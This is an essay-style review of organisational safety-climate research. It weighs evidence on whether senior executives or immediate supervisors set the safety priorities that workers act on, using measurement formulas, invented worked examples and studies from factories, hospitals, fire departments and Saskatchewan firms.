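# Senior executives and immediate supervisors: who sets the safety priorities that staff act on

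## What safety climate is and how it is measured at two levels

Safety climate is a workforce's shared perception of how much priority safety really gets when it competes with goals such as speed or cost. Organizational psychologists have studied it since 1980, mostly by questionnaire, in factories, hospitals, mines, transport and energy production. Many of them now measure it separately for executives (the chief executive and the rest of the top management team) and for supervisors (the people who directly assign, check and judge someone's work). They disagree about which of the two determines what staff do.

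Safety climate is the conclusion that workers come to share about whether their company wants safety checks done even when work is late. Suppose a plant's chief executive opens every year with the words "safety first", but one afternoon, when the line is behind schedule, a supervisor tells a machine operator, "skip the check, we are late". Both outrank her and speak for the company, so which of them she acts on depends largely on what she has seen before. If the supervisor has waived the check on every late shift this year and nobody above him has objected, she has good grounds to think that the company wants the check only when there is time for it. If the executives have removed supervisors for this sort of thing, she has grounds to think that the company wants the check done even on late shifts.

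Safety climate is narrower than safety culture, which covers an organization's broader, slower-changing values and assumptions about safety. Neal and Griffin, in *Safety Climate and Safety Behaviour*, confine climate to people's perceptions of policies, procedures and practices, and treat culture as also including the attitudes and beliefs behind a group's reactions to risk. Griffin and Curcuruto (2016), in *Safety Climate in Organizations*, describe climate as the surface of culture and compare a climate survey to a snapshot. In practice, an operator can report whether her supervisor stops the line for a missing guard much more easily than she can report an assumption that everyone around her has held for so long that nobody mentions it.

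In practice, people use "culture" and "climate" loosely. Griffin and Curcuruto note that numerous studies of "culture" rely on climate questionnaires. Bergman and Payne (2018) observe in *Interdisciplinary collaborations facilitate safety climate research* that "safety culture" in the safety practitioners' literature corresponds to what organizational scientists call climate. So a company that announces a safety culture survey may well be running a climate survey.

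### From one score per company to two

Dov Zohar, a psychologist at the Technion, was the first to formally define safety climate, in a 1980 study of 20 Israeli factories, as Judge, Mosher and Simpson recount in *Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis to Identify Factors Influencing Safety Climate*. He wrote a 40-item questionnaire, found that workers in the same factory gave similar answers, and used their average score as the measure of the factory's climate. Safety inspectors tended to judge safety programmes more effective in factories with higher scores.

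One score per factory fits the assumption that climate belongs to the company as a whole, but the questions fitted it less well. In *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, Zohar himself and his colleague Gil Luria (2005) note that some parts of the original scale concerned the company, such as the status of safety officers and the effect of safe conduct on promotion, while another part, the effect of safe conduct on a worker's social standing, concerned the shop floor. A factory with lukewarm managers at every level could therefore get the same middling score as one with keen executives and indifferent supervisors.

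Twenty years after the first survey, Zohar (2000), in *A group-level model of safety climate*, compared the 53 work groups of a single manufacturing company. His new scale covered only what supervisors did about safety. Members of a group largely agreed with one another, but the groups differed even though they had the same executives and rules, which suggests that climate is not purely a property of the company. The scores also predicted "microaccidents" over the five months after the survey. Zohar used this term for minor injuries on the job that depend on behaviour and need medical attention.

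Researchers distinguish organization-level climate, which people judge by what top management does, from group-level climate, which they judge by what their immediate supervisor does. Zohar and Luria's 2005 study of 36 plants covered both in one questionnaire.

### Why priority, and not the number of rules

Zohar and Luria define the level of a safety climate as a priority on which members agree, not as an objective assessment of the procedures. Two plants can have the same written procedure for isolating a machine before repair but different climates, because in one of them everybody knows that the procedure is ignored when an order is due. Counting safety rules or having an inspector grade them would be simpler, but it would not measure this difference.

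Safety's priority is relative to other goals, such as output, that need the same time and money. Staff can see how safety ranks only when it conflicts with one of these goals, because a supervisor gives up nothing by insisting on a safety check on a quiet day with no deadline. In a conflict, staff see the enacted priority, which managers show by what they reward, fund or allow, rather than the priority managers declare.

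A single incident shows little about a supervisor's priorities, because a supervisor who waives a check may have a reason that day. According to Zohar and Luria, people therefore look for a pattern across events, use it to work out how goals are ranked, and infer from that ranking which behaviour is likely to bring reward and support. If supervisors repeatedly ignore safety problems, or attend to them only when production allows, workers conclude that speed is more likely to be rewarded than care, even where official policy puts safety first. Even a pattern unfavourable to safety is informative, provided it is clear and stable.

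Some evidence for this account comes from Zohar and Luria's (2004) *Climate as a social-cognitive construction of supervisory safety practices*, which studied army field units in situations where safety conflicted with completing the mission. The larger the share of decisions in which a unit's leader favoured safety, the higher the unit's safety climate. The more consistent those decisions were across situations, the more closely members agreed in their perceptions of the climate. A weakness of the study is that it used leaders' scripts (their habitual ways of handling a type of situation) as a stand-in for conduct, and these may present a leader more favourably than an observer would. Still, the two results are separate, and both fit the theory that members judge the priority of safety by how often their leader chooses it, and agree more when the leader's choices are predictable.

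### The two halves of a questionnaire

The 2005 questionnaire has 16 statements about top management and 16 about the direct supervisor, and workers rate each from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). One statement is that top management "is strict about working safely when work falls behind schedule". The closest statement about the direct supervisor is that he or she "refuses to ignore safety rules when work falls behind schedule". Workers therefore rate both levels of management on the same conflict between safety and schedule. The operator in the example might well give her executives a 4 on the first statement and her supervisor a 1 on the second.

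The researchers then average the answers about top management across the company, because everyone in it has the same top management. They average the answers about supervisors within each team.

A safety climate item has to be about what the group or its managers value, even though one person answers it. For *The Development and Validation of a Cross-Industry Safety Climate Measure*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2017) collected 1,504 items from 62 existing questionnaires and discarded 570 because they did not fit the definition of climate. Some concerned the respondent's own conduct ("I regularly contribute to our safety efforts"), and others concerned personal beliefs or the danger of the job. "My job is hazardous" does not measure climate, because safety can be a high or low priority in a dangerous job. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010), an earlier meta-analysis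 (a statistical pooling of many studies), showed that questionnaires with irrelevant content overstated the link between climate and injuries.

Even a well-worded questionnaire has two limits when used to compare the influence of executives and supervisors. The questions about top management measure what workers believe about executives, whom many of them rarely meet. Those beliefs may come partly from the supervisor, so the answers about the two levels may be less independent than they appear.

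The other limit is that the scores do not separate managers' talk from their actions. Zohar and Luria included statements about what managers say, such as whether they hold safety-awareness events, along with statements about what they enforce and what they teach. A factor analysis, which groups statements by how similarly people answer them, identified these three kinds. But workers' answers to the three kinds were so strongly correlated, above 0.80 in the half about top management, that the researchers used a single score for each level. This is a little awkward for a theory that relies so heavily on the gap between declared and enacted priorities. Perhaps managers who talk about safety mostly do enforce it, or perhaps workers form one general impression of a manager and mark every statement to match.

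### Level, strength and variability

Suppose that three teams in one company, with five members each, answer a single statement about their supervisor. The scores are invented.

| Team | Answers | Climate level (mean) | Spread within the team (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 5, 5, 3, 1, 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Climate level is the average score members give to safety's priority. Climate strength is how closely their scores agree, so a small spread means a strong climate. Team A has a high, strong climate. Team B's climate is just as strong but low. Its members agree that safety comes second, as one would expect if their supervisor always waives the check. Team C's average is 3.0, but only one member in five gave that score. Perhaps the supervisor is strict with some members and lax with others, or is inconsistent from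 week to week.

Climate variability is a company-level measure of how much group-level climate differs between teams. Here it is 1.0, the standard deviation of the three team means (4, 2 and 3). An executive who saw only the company-wide average of 3.0 would not know that Team B's mean was 2. Real differences tend to be smaller. In the plants that Zohar and Luria surveyed, variability averaged 0.60 on the same five-point scale, and the spread within a work group averaged 0.88.

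### When a team average means something

Team C shows why researchers check before they average. A mean can always be calculated, but if the members share no perception there is no climate for it to describe. The usual check on a single team is an agreement index, written r<sub>wg</sub>, which compares the variance of the actual answers with the variance that random answering would produce:

r<sub>wg</sub> = 1 − (observed variance ÷ variance of random answers)

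If people picked each of five answers equally often, the variance would be 2. The answers in Team A have a variance of 0.5, so its index is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Team B has the same index. Team C has a variance of 4 and an index of −1, because its members disagree more than people answering at random would. By convention, researchers look for at least 0.70, so only Teams A and B pass. Using a version of the index for multiple items, Zohar and Luria found a median of 0.84 for the companies and 0.80 for the work groups. The lowest values were 0.56 and 0.60, so a few units fell below 0.70.

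The benchmark is generous because real respondents seldom use the whole scale. If everybody in an industry tends to mark 3 or 4, a team will seem to agree even when its members share only that habit. Zohar and Luria raise this problem themselves, which is why they measured climate strength by the plain standard deviation.

Agreement within teams is also not enough to show that supervisors matter. Imagine a company in which every member of every team answers 4. Agreement is perfect, yet the teams do not differ, and a researcher could learn nothing there about the influence of one supervisor as against another. This is where ICC(1) comes in, the share of the variation in individual answers that lies between units and not within them. For teams of equal size k,

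ICC(1) = (MSB − MSW) ÷ (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)

MSW is the average variance within the teams, and MSB is k times the variance of the team means. In the invented company, MSW is (0.5 + 0.5 + 4)/3, or about 1.67, and MSB is 5 × 1 = 5. ICC(1) is then 3.33/11.67, or about 0.29. If Team C, whose members disagree, were left out, ICC(1) would be 0.79.

Real values are lower. Zohar and Luria report 0.22 for organization-level climate and 0.17 for group-level climate. The second figure means that about a sixth of the variation in workers' answers about their supervisors was between teams. The rest was between members of the same team, due to differences in temperament, experience, or treatment by the supervisor, or to error. Zohar and Luria judged these values, together with the agreement figures, sufficient to treat the averages as climates, and by the field's standards they are. Two people under the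 same supervisor can still see him quite differently.

The argument for averaging a team's answers is that individual differences partly cancel out. One operator may have quarrelled with her supervisor and another may play football with him, so Beus and colleagues argue that the team's mean reflects its common situation more accurately than any single answer. If so, shared climate should be more closely related to injuries than individual perceptions are. *Safety Climate and Injuries*, a meta-analysis, did find this. In the 2017 questionnaire study, the association with past incidents was nearly twice as strong for work groups as for individuals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

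Separate scores for executives and supervisors let researchers test which level is associated with safe conduct, but they disagree about the answer. Some hold that supervisors determine how safely staff work, because they praise, correct and assign work every day. Others hold that executives do, because they control budgets, promotions and the production targets that supervisors have to meet. A third view is that each level's effect depends on the other, so a supervisor's insistence on a safety check may influence staff more or less depending on what executives are known to want.

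## The case that immediate supervisors decide

Those who believe supervisors decide accept that executives write the rules, but argue that the immediate supervisor is nearly always the one who applies them, bends them or lets them lapse day to day. Zohar built this idea into the theory of safety climate. Marcel Simard and Alain Marchand came to a similar view in the 1990s from studies of plants in Quebec. The psychologist Judith Komaki, who observed managers at work, supplied much of the detail about what effective supervisors do.

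### Why supervisors have to interpret the rules

Zohar and Luria identify several sources of supervisory discretion, meaning a supervisor's freedom to interpret or set aside company policy. The most obvious is that people, machines and surroundings combine in more ways than anyone writing a procedure can foresee. A rule may require an operator to isolate her machine before clearing a jam but not specify whether a half-stuck label counts as a jam. Company demands also conflict. If isolating the machine would delay an order, someone on the shop floor has to decide whether safety or the deadline comes first, because the executives are not there to do it.

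The other sources are personal. Formal procedures govern only part of how a supervisor deals with each member of the team, so he may let an experienced operator skip a step that he would insist on with a newcomer. His own beliefs also matter, since a supervisor who blames accidents on careless workers will probably enforce the rules differently from one who blames worn-out equipment. Supervisors have more room for judgment in some jobs than in others. Detailed procedures cover less of maintenance work than of production-line work, for instance, because maintenance problems are more varied.

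The 2005 survey of 36 plants gives a rough idea of how much supervisors differ. The standard deviation of group-level climate was 0.72 across all 401 work groups and averaged 0.60 within a single company. Squaring these figures gives variances of 0.52 and 0.36, so roughly 70% of the variation in group-level climate was between teams that had the same executives. Some of that is measurement error, since each team's score came from about ten people. But if executives determined how every supervisor handled safety, teams in the same company should have differed a good deal less. The remaining 30% or so could reflect the executives' influence, along with other differences between plants, such as the industry and the machinery.

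### Daily praise and the annual review

Discretion shows only that supervisors can treat safety differently. Zohar and Luria explain why staff would follow the supervisor's priorities rather than the company's by comparing the consequences that each level controls. Company policy governs annual performance reviews, pay rises and transfers. Supervisors give praise and criticism and assign the better and worse jobs and shifts. The supervisor's consequences are immediate and daily, while the company's are delayed and often uncertain. An operator who stops to isolate her machine may hear "what kept you?" within a minute, but the review that might credit her caution could be eight months away.

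Workers need supervision even though they have an interest in protecting themselves. Zohar and Luria (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, cite National Safety Council figures that attribute about 40% of work accidents to workers not using the protective gear provided, a share that had not changed in over 20 years. They argue that working safely is immediately slower, harder and less comfortable, while the injury it prevents was unlikely anyway.

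Two findings from research on decisions support the argument. Richard Herrnstein and colleagues studied melioration, the tendency to choose whichever option brings the greater immediate reward, even if choosing it repeatedly leaves a person worse off in the long run. Greg Barron and Ido Erev studied recency, the tendency to judge an option by its last few outcomes rather than its whole record.

An invented example shows how these tendencies favour the supervisor. Suppose that skipping a check saves the operator effort worth 1 point, and that one skip in a thousand causes her an injury equal to a loss of 2,000 points. The average loss from injury is then 2 points per skip, which outweighs the 1 point saved. But if she goes by her last twenty skips, the chance that none of them caused an injury is 0.999<sup>20</sup>, or about 98%, in which case skipping will seem to have only benefits.

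Now suppose that her supervisor catches three skips in ten and gives her a reprimand each time, which she feels as a loss of 5 points. She loses only 1.5 points per skip to reprimands on average, less than she loses to injuries. But the chance of twenty skips without a reprimand is 0.7<sup>20</sup>, or less than one in a thousand, so she will almost certainly have been reprimanded recently. A pay cut of 345 points after a year of 230 skips would also average 1.5 points per skip, but it would come when the habit was a year old.

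The same reasoning applies to a supervisor who reprimands people for being slow, because frequent consequences make a supervisor influential whether he favours safety or output. Many supervisors may favour output, judging by what they talk about. Before a trial that Zohar published in 2002, safety came up in only 9% of the supervisors' exchanges with workers. In an oil refinery that Zohar and Luria studied later, the figures at the start were about 35% in the refining section and 25% in canning and distribution. Zohar told Canadian HR Reporter, in *Production often takes priority over safety*, that a company may have a safety vision statement on the wall while workers hear about, and answer for, how much and how fast they produce.

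The strength of praise relative to pay is less settled. In their 2003 paper, Zohar and Luria wrote that meta-analytic research by Alexander Stajkovic and Fred Luthans consistently found personal attention and recognition from superiors to be the strongest incentive in organizations. In 2005 they made the more cautious claim that such informal incentives are as strong as, or stronger than, "the delayed personnel outcomes that they signal". If employees value praise partly because it signals a pay rise, some of its influence comes from whoever controls pay.

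The argument from frequency does not always favour the supervisor, either. Piece-rate pay attaches a consequence to every unit an operator finishes, and executives decide whether to use it. Melioration and recency suggest that staff are influenced by whoever controls the frequent, immediate consequences, which in most workplaces is the supervisor.

### Supervisors who watch the work

Supervisors can praise or correct only what they know about. *Toward effective supervision* (Komaki, 1986) compared 24 managers from the top and bottom 28% in ability to motivate others. Observers watched each manager at least 20 times for 30 minutes and classified the manager's behaviour. Most categories of behaviour did not distinguish the two groups. The main difference was that effective managers spent significantly more time monitoring, which means collecting information about performance. They did this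 through work sampling, Komaki's term for inspecting the work or watching people do it.

The two groups did not differ in how much time they spent on consequences, or in how positive or negative these were. This counts against the idea that good supervisors simply praise and criticize more. The difference may lie in what they praise. Two supervisors may each say "well done" five times a day, but only the one who has seen the operator refit a guard can praise the operator for doing so.

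Komaki, Desselles and Bowman (1989), in *Definitely Not A Breeze*, did find a role for consequences. They arranged a round-robin sailing regatta, had trained observers record what 19 skippers did, and measured effectiveness mainly by the series standings. Skippers who monitored more and gave more consequences during the races tended to do better. The direction of cause is uncertain, since a skipper has more to approve of when the crew is sailing well. In a later book, Komaki names monitoring performance and communicating consequences as the marks of an effective manager.

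Neither study used safety as its outcome. Zohar and Luria make the link to safety by comparing supervisors with "behavioural safety" programmes. In these programmes, outside observers or co-workers typically record how many people in a work group follow a rule, such as wearing earplugs, and post the results on a chart. Reviews of these programmes report strong effects. Zohar and Luria argue that an effective supervisor gets the same information and gives the same kind of feedback during an ordinary day. This reasonably extends Komaki's findings, but her studies show only that some supervisors are more effective than others and do not compare supervisors with executives.

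### Fifty-three teams under the same executives

The view relies heavily on Zohar's 2000 comparison of 53 work groups for evidence about injuries. His questionnaire had ten statements in two sets. The action set covered how the supervisor responds to what workers do, such as whether he "says a good word" when he sees a job done by the safety rules. The expectation set covered what he seems to want, and included the statement that when pressure builds up "my supervisor wants us to work faster, rather than by the rules". Agreeing with it lowered the score.

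Zohar counted microaccidents, which leave a medical record and are more common than serious accidents, which are usually too rare to show differences between small teams over five months. Poorer climate scores were still linked to more microaccidents after he controlled for group and individual risk factors, so dangerous jobs alone do not explain the link.

This is better evidence than most surveys provide, for two reasons. The injury figures did not depend on the memory of the people who rated their supervisors, and the injuries happened after the ratings, so they cannot have lowered them. Earlier injuries could have, however, because a team that had had a bad year might have rated its supervisor harshly and then gone on having accidents for reasons unrelated to the supervisor.

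Because the study covered a single company, all 53 groups had the same executives, so it could not measure the executives' influence. If a new chief executive had raised safe conduct equally in every group, the differences between the groups would have stayed the same. Zohar's result is therefore good evidence that supervisors matter, but it does not show that they matter more than executives.

### What executives added in the Quebec plants

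Simard and Marchand made that comparison by analysing both levels together. IRSST's *Worker participation in occupational accident prevention*, from Quebec's institute for research on workplace safety, lists one of their papers on whether work groups comply with safety rules and another on whether work groups take safety initiatives. The distinction matters because staff can follow every rule and still not report a hazard that no rule mentions. Zohar and Luria, citing papers from 1995 and 1997, report that supervisors' safety practices were the main predictor of safe behaviour and that top management's commitment had only a "limited incremental effect".

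An incremental effect is the improvement in prediction from adding one factor when another is already in the model. With two predictors, the share of variation they explain together is

R² = (r<sub>S</sub>² + r<sub>E</sub>² − 2 × r<sub>S</sub> × r<sub>E</sub> × r<sub>SE</sub>) ÷ (1 − r<sub>SE</sub>²)

Here r<sub>S</sub> is the correlation between supervisors' practices and safe behaviour, r<sub>E</sub> is the correlation between executives' commitment and safe behaviour, and r<sub>SE</sub> is the correlation between supervisors' practices and executives' commitment. Suppose, again with invented figures, that these are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5. Supervisors' practices alone explain 25% of the variation in behaviour, and executives' commitment alone explains 9%. Together they explain 25.3%, so executives' commitment adds 0.3 percentage points.

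The Quebec result suggests that once we know how a team's supervisor handles safety, knowing how committed top management is adds little to a prediction of how the team behaves. It doesn't show that executives in this example hardly matter, because the improvement in prediction would be tiny whether they had no influence or had a good deal that reached staff almost entirely through supervisors. Researchers have since tested the separate question of whether the executives' effect passes through supervisors.

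### Studies that asked about both levels

*Safety leadership* (McCaughey, Halbesleben, Savage and colleagues, 2013) provides evidence from outside manufacturing. The study surveyed 1,272 food service and environmental services workers at 11 acute care hospitals. It adapted patient safety questionnaires to ask about staff safety, with separate questions about unit supervisors and hospital management. Workers who saw their supervisor take safety seriously had better perceptions of safety and rated their unit as a safer place to work. Those with poor perceptions of safety were twice as likely to report an injury.

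In a news article about the study, headlined *Supervisors are key to creating safety climate*, McCaughey reports the same association for senior management as for supervisors. The findings are therefore evidence that supervisors matter, but not that they matter more than executives. Workers also reported their own injuries, and being injured may lower a worker's opinion of the hospital's safety.

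Kessler, Lucianetti, Pindek and Spector (2020), in *Walking the talk*, compared group and organizational safety climate in a sample of 579 employees in 161 groups and 53 organizations. Climate assessed by group explained more of the variance in safety outcomes than climate assessed by organization. Supervisors who followed the safety rules themselves made a difference beyond that of climate.

This is the most direct support for the supervisors' case among the recent surveys, though the comparison is not quite even. An organization-level score can only account for differences between organizations, while group scores can also account for differences between teams in the same organization. This gives group scores an advantage whenever outcomes vary from team to team. The estimates are also likely to be noisy, because there were about three groups per organization and fewer than four respondents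 per group.

Surveys of American fire departments give less consistent results. *An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes* reports two survey waves that scored management commitment and supervisor support separately. In the first wave, with 17,627 people in 275 departments, each additional point for management commitment was associated with 2% lower odds of an injury in the past year, and each point for supervisor support with 5% lower odds. That favours supervisors, if a point means about the same on both scales. In the second wave, however, the reported association was for management commitment in volunteer departments, with 10% lower odds per point. Both waves used convenience samples, so neither is strong evidence alone, but together they do not show a stronger association for supervisors everywhere.

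### Who chooses the supervisors?

A critic can accept all these findings and still argue that supervisors get their priorities from executives. Executives decide, directly or through middle managers, who becomes a supervisor, what a supervisor must deliver and who gets promoted. If the company promotes those who ship on time and ignores skipped checks, a supervisor who waives a check is doing what the executives reward. On this view, he is passing on their decision and appears to make it himself because he works closely with the staff.

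Zohar and Luria concede much of this. They say that supervisors may interpret company policy only within the limits it sets, and that the company expects them to carry out procedures, not redefine them. They go further in their 2003 paper, where they point out that supervisors answer directly for speed and productivity, while many companies leave their responsibility for safety vague. Safe work is slower, so supervisors have the most to lose from it when pressure is highest. They conclude that supervisors will not maintain better safety practices unless the managers above them keep giving safety high priority under pressure. In their own trials, they therefore involved section managers and senior managers as well as supervisors.

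Those who think supervisors decide reply that executives' limits leave supervisors a lot of discretion. Supervisors under the same executives, with the same targets, still run teams with quite different safety climates, and in the company Zohar studied, those differences predicted who got hurt. Pressure from above that is the same for every team cannot explain the differences between them.

Executives can treat departments differently, by putting their strictest supervisors in the most dangerous section or by pressing one department harder than another. In the refinery, safety came up more often in the refining section, which had the more serious hazards, than in canning and distribution. The supervisors there may have responded to the danger themselves, or managers above them may have demanded more attention to safety. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

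The reply is therefore stronger as an account of how staff behave than of what ultimately causes that behaviour. An operator whose supervisor always waives the check has little reason to act on the chief executive's wishes, even if she knows them. But a chief executive who dismissed supervisors for waiving checks would change how supervisors behave, and we cannot tell by how much from evidence on teams under the same executives.

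## The case that senior executives decide

A supervisor may make the final decision on whether an operator does a safety check, but executives decide how often the supervisor has to choose between the check and the schedule, and what consequences he faces for his choice. A chief executive can influence the operator without ever meeting her. Budgets determine whether the plant replaces a machine that keeps jamming, and staffing levels determine whether anyone can cover for an operator who stops. The delivery date determines how long she can stop before the order is late, and the criteria for promotion determine whether a supervisor who lets her stop has good prospects in the company.

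Those who hold this view can accept that strict and lax supervisors run their teams differently. They would add that both teams would be safer with more time, more people or a newer machine, none of which a supervisor can authorize.

### A deadline with no room for safe work

Suppose the executives of a bottling plant have promised a customer 9,600 bottles by Friday evening. The labelling machine handles 200 bottles an hour, so the order needs 48 hours of running time, and the team has five ten-hour days. The machine jams about 20 times a week. Clearing a jam takes 15 minutes if the operator isolates the machine first, and 3 minutes if she reaches in while the power is on.

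An operator's supervisor wants her to isolate the machine every time she clears a jam. He has 50 hours for the week, and the other work takes 48. Isolating the machine adds 5 hours, for a total of 53, while clearing jams the quick way adds 1, for a total of 49. He asks for three hours of overtime, but the executives have frozen overtime. A second operator would not make the machine run faster.

The supervisor can still insist on isolation, but he will then deliver 9,000 bottles, 600 short of the order, and the executives decide what happens to him. If they replace him after two late orders with someone who lets operators reach in without isolation, he will have protected his team for only a fortnight.

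The executives could end the conflict by paying for the overtime or promising the order for Monday, and the supervisor would not need to be braver or better at his job. But this would not guarantee safe work. The team could just fit an order for 9,000 bottles into the week while clearing every jam safely, yet a lax supervisor might still let operators reach in to finish four hours early. Executives can set a schedule that rules out safe work, but when the schedule allows it, the team's safety still depends on the supervisor.

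Tight deadlines may also affect safety climate directly. He, Wang and Payne (2019) argue in *How is safety climate formed?* that people who must finish many tasks quickly and meet strict deadlines whatever the consequences are likely to infer that safety is not a priority. Workers in the bottling plant would be right to infer this, regardless of what the supervisor told them.

### What chief executives assess

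A chief executive's concern for safety can be sincere and still change little. Sean Tucker, who studies occupational safety at the University of Regina, gave the example of Tony Hayward, then chief executive of BP, in a 2015 conference talk. Hayward told a Stanford audience in 2009 that at a BP worker's funeral, the man's mother had beaten on Hayward's chest and asked why he had let it happen. He said the encounter had convinced him that a leader has a duty of care to everyone in the organization, but BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded months after the Stanford talk.

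Performance reviews show which priorities an organization acts on better than written policies do, because reviews affect careers. *Leading to Safety* (Tucker, 2016) reports a survey of 46 chief executives and other heads of organizations in Saskatchewan, Canada. About 91% had reviewed their organization's written safety policy in the past year, but only 64% counted safety when they evaluated their senior managers. One respondent said this was difficult because safety takes training time and money away from customer services, and managers already have to meet long-standing targets for those services.

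### Fifty-four organizations in Saskatchewan

Evidence that senior executives set the priorities staff act on has to come from comparisons between organizations, because teams in the same company share the same executives. For a long time there was very little such evidence. In the slides for his talk *Fostering Leadership Commitment to Occupational Safety in Saskatchewan*, Tucker reports that he searched a research database for "safety climate" and "CEO" and found two articles.

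For *Safety in the C-Suite* (2016), Tucker, Ogunfowora and Ehr surveyed 229 members of top management teams, 1,398 supervisors and 2,714 frontline employees in 54 organizations, an average of about 4 executives, 26 supervisors and 50 frontline employees in each. The organizations had between 15 and 3,085 staff; 43% were public bodies, including health care providers, and 20% were manufacturers.

The executives rated how far the chief executive put safety first, the supervisors rated top management, and the frontline employees rated their supervisors and reported their own injuries. Where executives rated the chief executive higher, supervisors tended to rate top management higher too. Where supervisors rated top management higher, employees reported more support for safety from their supervisors. Individual employees who reported more support also reported fewer injuries.

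The researchers explain this chain by social learning. Executives learn from the chief executive how safety ranks against other goals, supervisors learn it from the executives, and employees learn it from the supervisors. Resources would explain the results equally well, because the questions about chief executives cover both the example they set and the money they provide. The questions include whether the chief executive supports safety events, provides the necessary equipment and considers safety when setting production schedules.

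Different people rated each level, which was an improvement on the usual survey, where a cheerful employee may give everybody high marks. The last link, between supervisors and injuries, lacks this protection because the same employees rated their supervisors and reported their injuries, as in the hospital survey.

Tucker and Germain (2017) write in *New Research* that the chief executive's direct influence extends mostly to the inner circle of senior managers. They reject the "romance of leadership", the belief that a leader's charisma directly determines how an organization fares. OHS Insider's *Brief Senior Management* goes further and concludes that chief executives have no direct impact on worker safety, a stronger claim than the evidence justifies. The study supports one route from the chief executive to the employee but does not rule out others. For instance, a new machine guard protects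 an operator regardless of her supervisor's opinion of it.

A separate analysis of the same organizations suggests that formal incentives can partly substitute for ethical leadership by the chief executive. Where senior managers' performance reviews covered safety, top management's support for it was strong even under chief executives who scored low on ethical leadership. If that holds elsewhere, the criteria a company uses to judge its executives may matter more than who leads it.

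The sample limits what can be concluded from these findings. Most of the organizations had signed a public safety pledge, so their leaders probably cared more about safety than most leaders do. A few of the "chief executives" were regional vice-presidents, who had executives above them. In a firm of 15 people, the chief executive may well give employees their daily instructions, which makes it hard to distinguish an executive's influence from a supervisor's.

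### How strong the associations are

Tucker's project report gives correlations for 65 organizations, a set that partly overlaps with the 54. Each figure compares organizations by their average scores.

| Commitment to safety | Following safety rules | Taking safety initiatives | Injuries causing lost work time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, rated by other executives | 0.62 | 0.65 | −0.33 |
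| Top management, rated by employees | 0.74 | 0.80 | −0.54 |
| Supervisors, rated by employees | 0.63 | 0.70 | −0.47 |

The figures for the chief executive are mostly the lowest, but they may be the most trustworthy, because the people who rated the chief executive did not also report on conduct and injuries. The correlation of −0.33 means that the chief executive's commitment accounts for about 11% of the variation in lost-time injuries between organizations.

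The other two rows allow a rough comparison of executives with supervisors. Employees' ratings of the two were closely correlated (0.82). When these figures are put into the formula used for the Quebec plants, top management's commitment alone accounts for 29.2% of the differences in lost-time injuries, and adding supervisors' commitment raises this to only 29.4%. Supervisors' commitment alone accounts for 22.1%, so adding top management's raises the total by about 7 percentage points. Simard and Marchand had found the opposite in Quebec, where top management added little once they had taken supervisors into account.

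This is weaker support for executives than it looks. Averaging across an organization removes the differences between its supervisors, so the comparison favours executives, just as scores for separate teams favour supervisors. The gap between −0.54 and −0.47 could also be due to chance in a sample of this size. In a larger set of 102 organizations, top management and supervisors had nearly the same correlation with rule-following (0.61 and 0.63). Neither was related to employees' reports of minor injuries, which surprised Tucker.

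Thirty-one organizations took part two years running, so Tucker could compare ratings in one year with injuries in the next. The best predictor of lost-time injuries was whether senior managers said that their own performance reviews covered safety (−0.42). The chief executive's commitment came next (−0.35), then top management's (−0.33) and supervisors' (−0.24). That order fits the case that senior executives decide, but with so few organizations it could easily be due to chance. The one-year gap also doesn't establish what caused what. Ratings of top management hardly changed from year to year (the correlation was 0.84), so an organization with good ratings and few injuries had probably had both for some time.

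### Looking for a cause

One way to learn whether executives make work safer is to see what happens after they commit to it. The Saskatchewan Health and Safety Leadership Charter, the pledge that most of the surveyed organizations had signed, looks like such a case. According to Tucker's slides, signatory firms had a lost-time injury rate of 4.07% in the year before signing and 3.00% three years after.

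However, the rate for the whole province also fell, from 3.70% to 2.54% over the years Tucker charts. Some firms signed because they were doing badly, and firms that join at a low point tend to improve anyway. One said it had been among the 50 organizations with the worst injury rates. Tucker drew no conclusion about cause and effect.

Another way is to study something about chief executives that their workplaces could not have caused. Claims Journal's *CEOs Who Experience Natural Disasters Are More Likely to Lead Safer Workplaces* (2026) reports a finding of this kind in its headline, since a workplace's injury record cannot cause a natural disaster. The finding could still have other explanations. A disaster may have frightened the workforce as well as the chief executive, or boards that care about safety may prefer leaders who have been through one.

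The article presents the finding as part of growing evidence for the "tone at the top", the example and priorities that chief executives set. It also cites earlier studies linking executives' overconfidence and equity-based pay (pay in company shares or options) to weaker safety. Through such pay, someone else sets incentives for chief executives too.

### Management commitment as a predictor of injuries

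The 2010 meta-analysis *Safety Climate and Injuries* seems to give the executives' case broader support. It pooled results for overall safety climate and for separate dimensions of it, such as safety procedures and communication. Perceived management commitment to safety had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries, compared with −0.24 for overall climate. Safety reporting had an equally strong correlation, but it was based on three results, compared with ten for management commitment. Management commitment was the only dimension for which the researchers concluded that the link held across settings, and they estimated that the true correlation was between −0.41 and −0.18 in nearly all of them.

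A correlation of −0.30 accounts for 9% of the variation in injuries, and some of that may reflect the effect of injuries on people's opinion of management. "Management safety practices" had a correlation of only −0.09 with later injuries, which seems to count against stressing what executives do over what they believe. But that figure comes from six results that varied so widely that it is weak evidence either way.

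The meta-analysis did not compare executives with supervisors. It had no separate dimension for supervisors' commitment, and the only dimension named after supervisors was their competence, which the researchers did not count as part of safety climate. Its finding that management commitment ranks above dimensions such as procedures and communication therefore does not show that executives rank above supervisors.

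The review by He and colleagues is no more decisive. They pooled 136 studies covering 38 possible influences on safety climate. Interpersonal interactions, meaning the quality of people's relationships and exchanges at work, had the strongest association with safety climate, followed by general organizational climate and leadership.

The leadership result should not be credited entirely to executives, because He and colleagues classify leadership as a characteristic of supervisors. If anything, the ranking favours the case for supervisors, since interpersonal interactions include a leader's relationship with each team member. General organizational climate, which includes communication between groups and opportunities for professional growth, is probably closer to what executives control.

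Defenders of the executives' case can reply, as they can about the Quebec plants, that executives' influence may reach staff through supervisors. He and colleagues themselves expect more distant influences on safety climate to correlate with it more weakly. But most of the pooled studies measured everything at the same time, so they cannot show which influence came first.

### Who counts as "management"?

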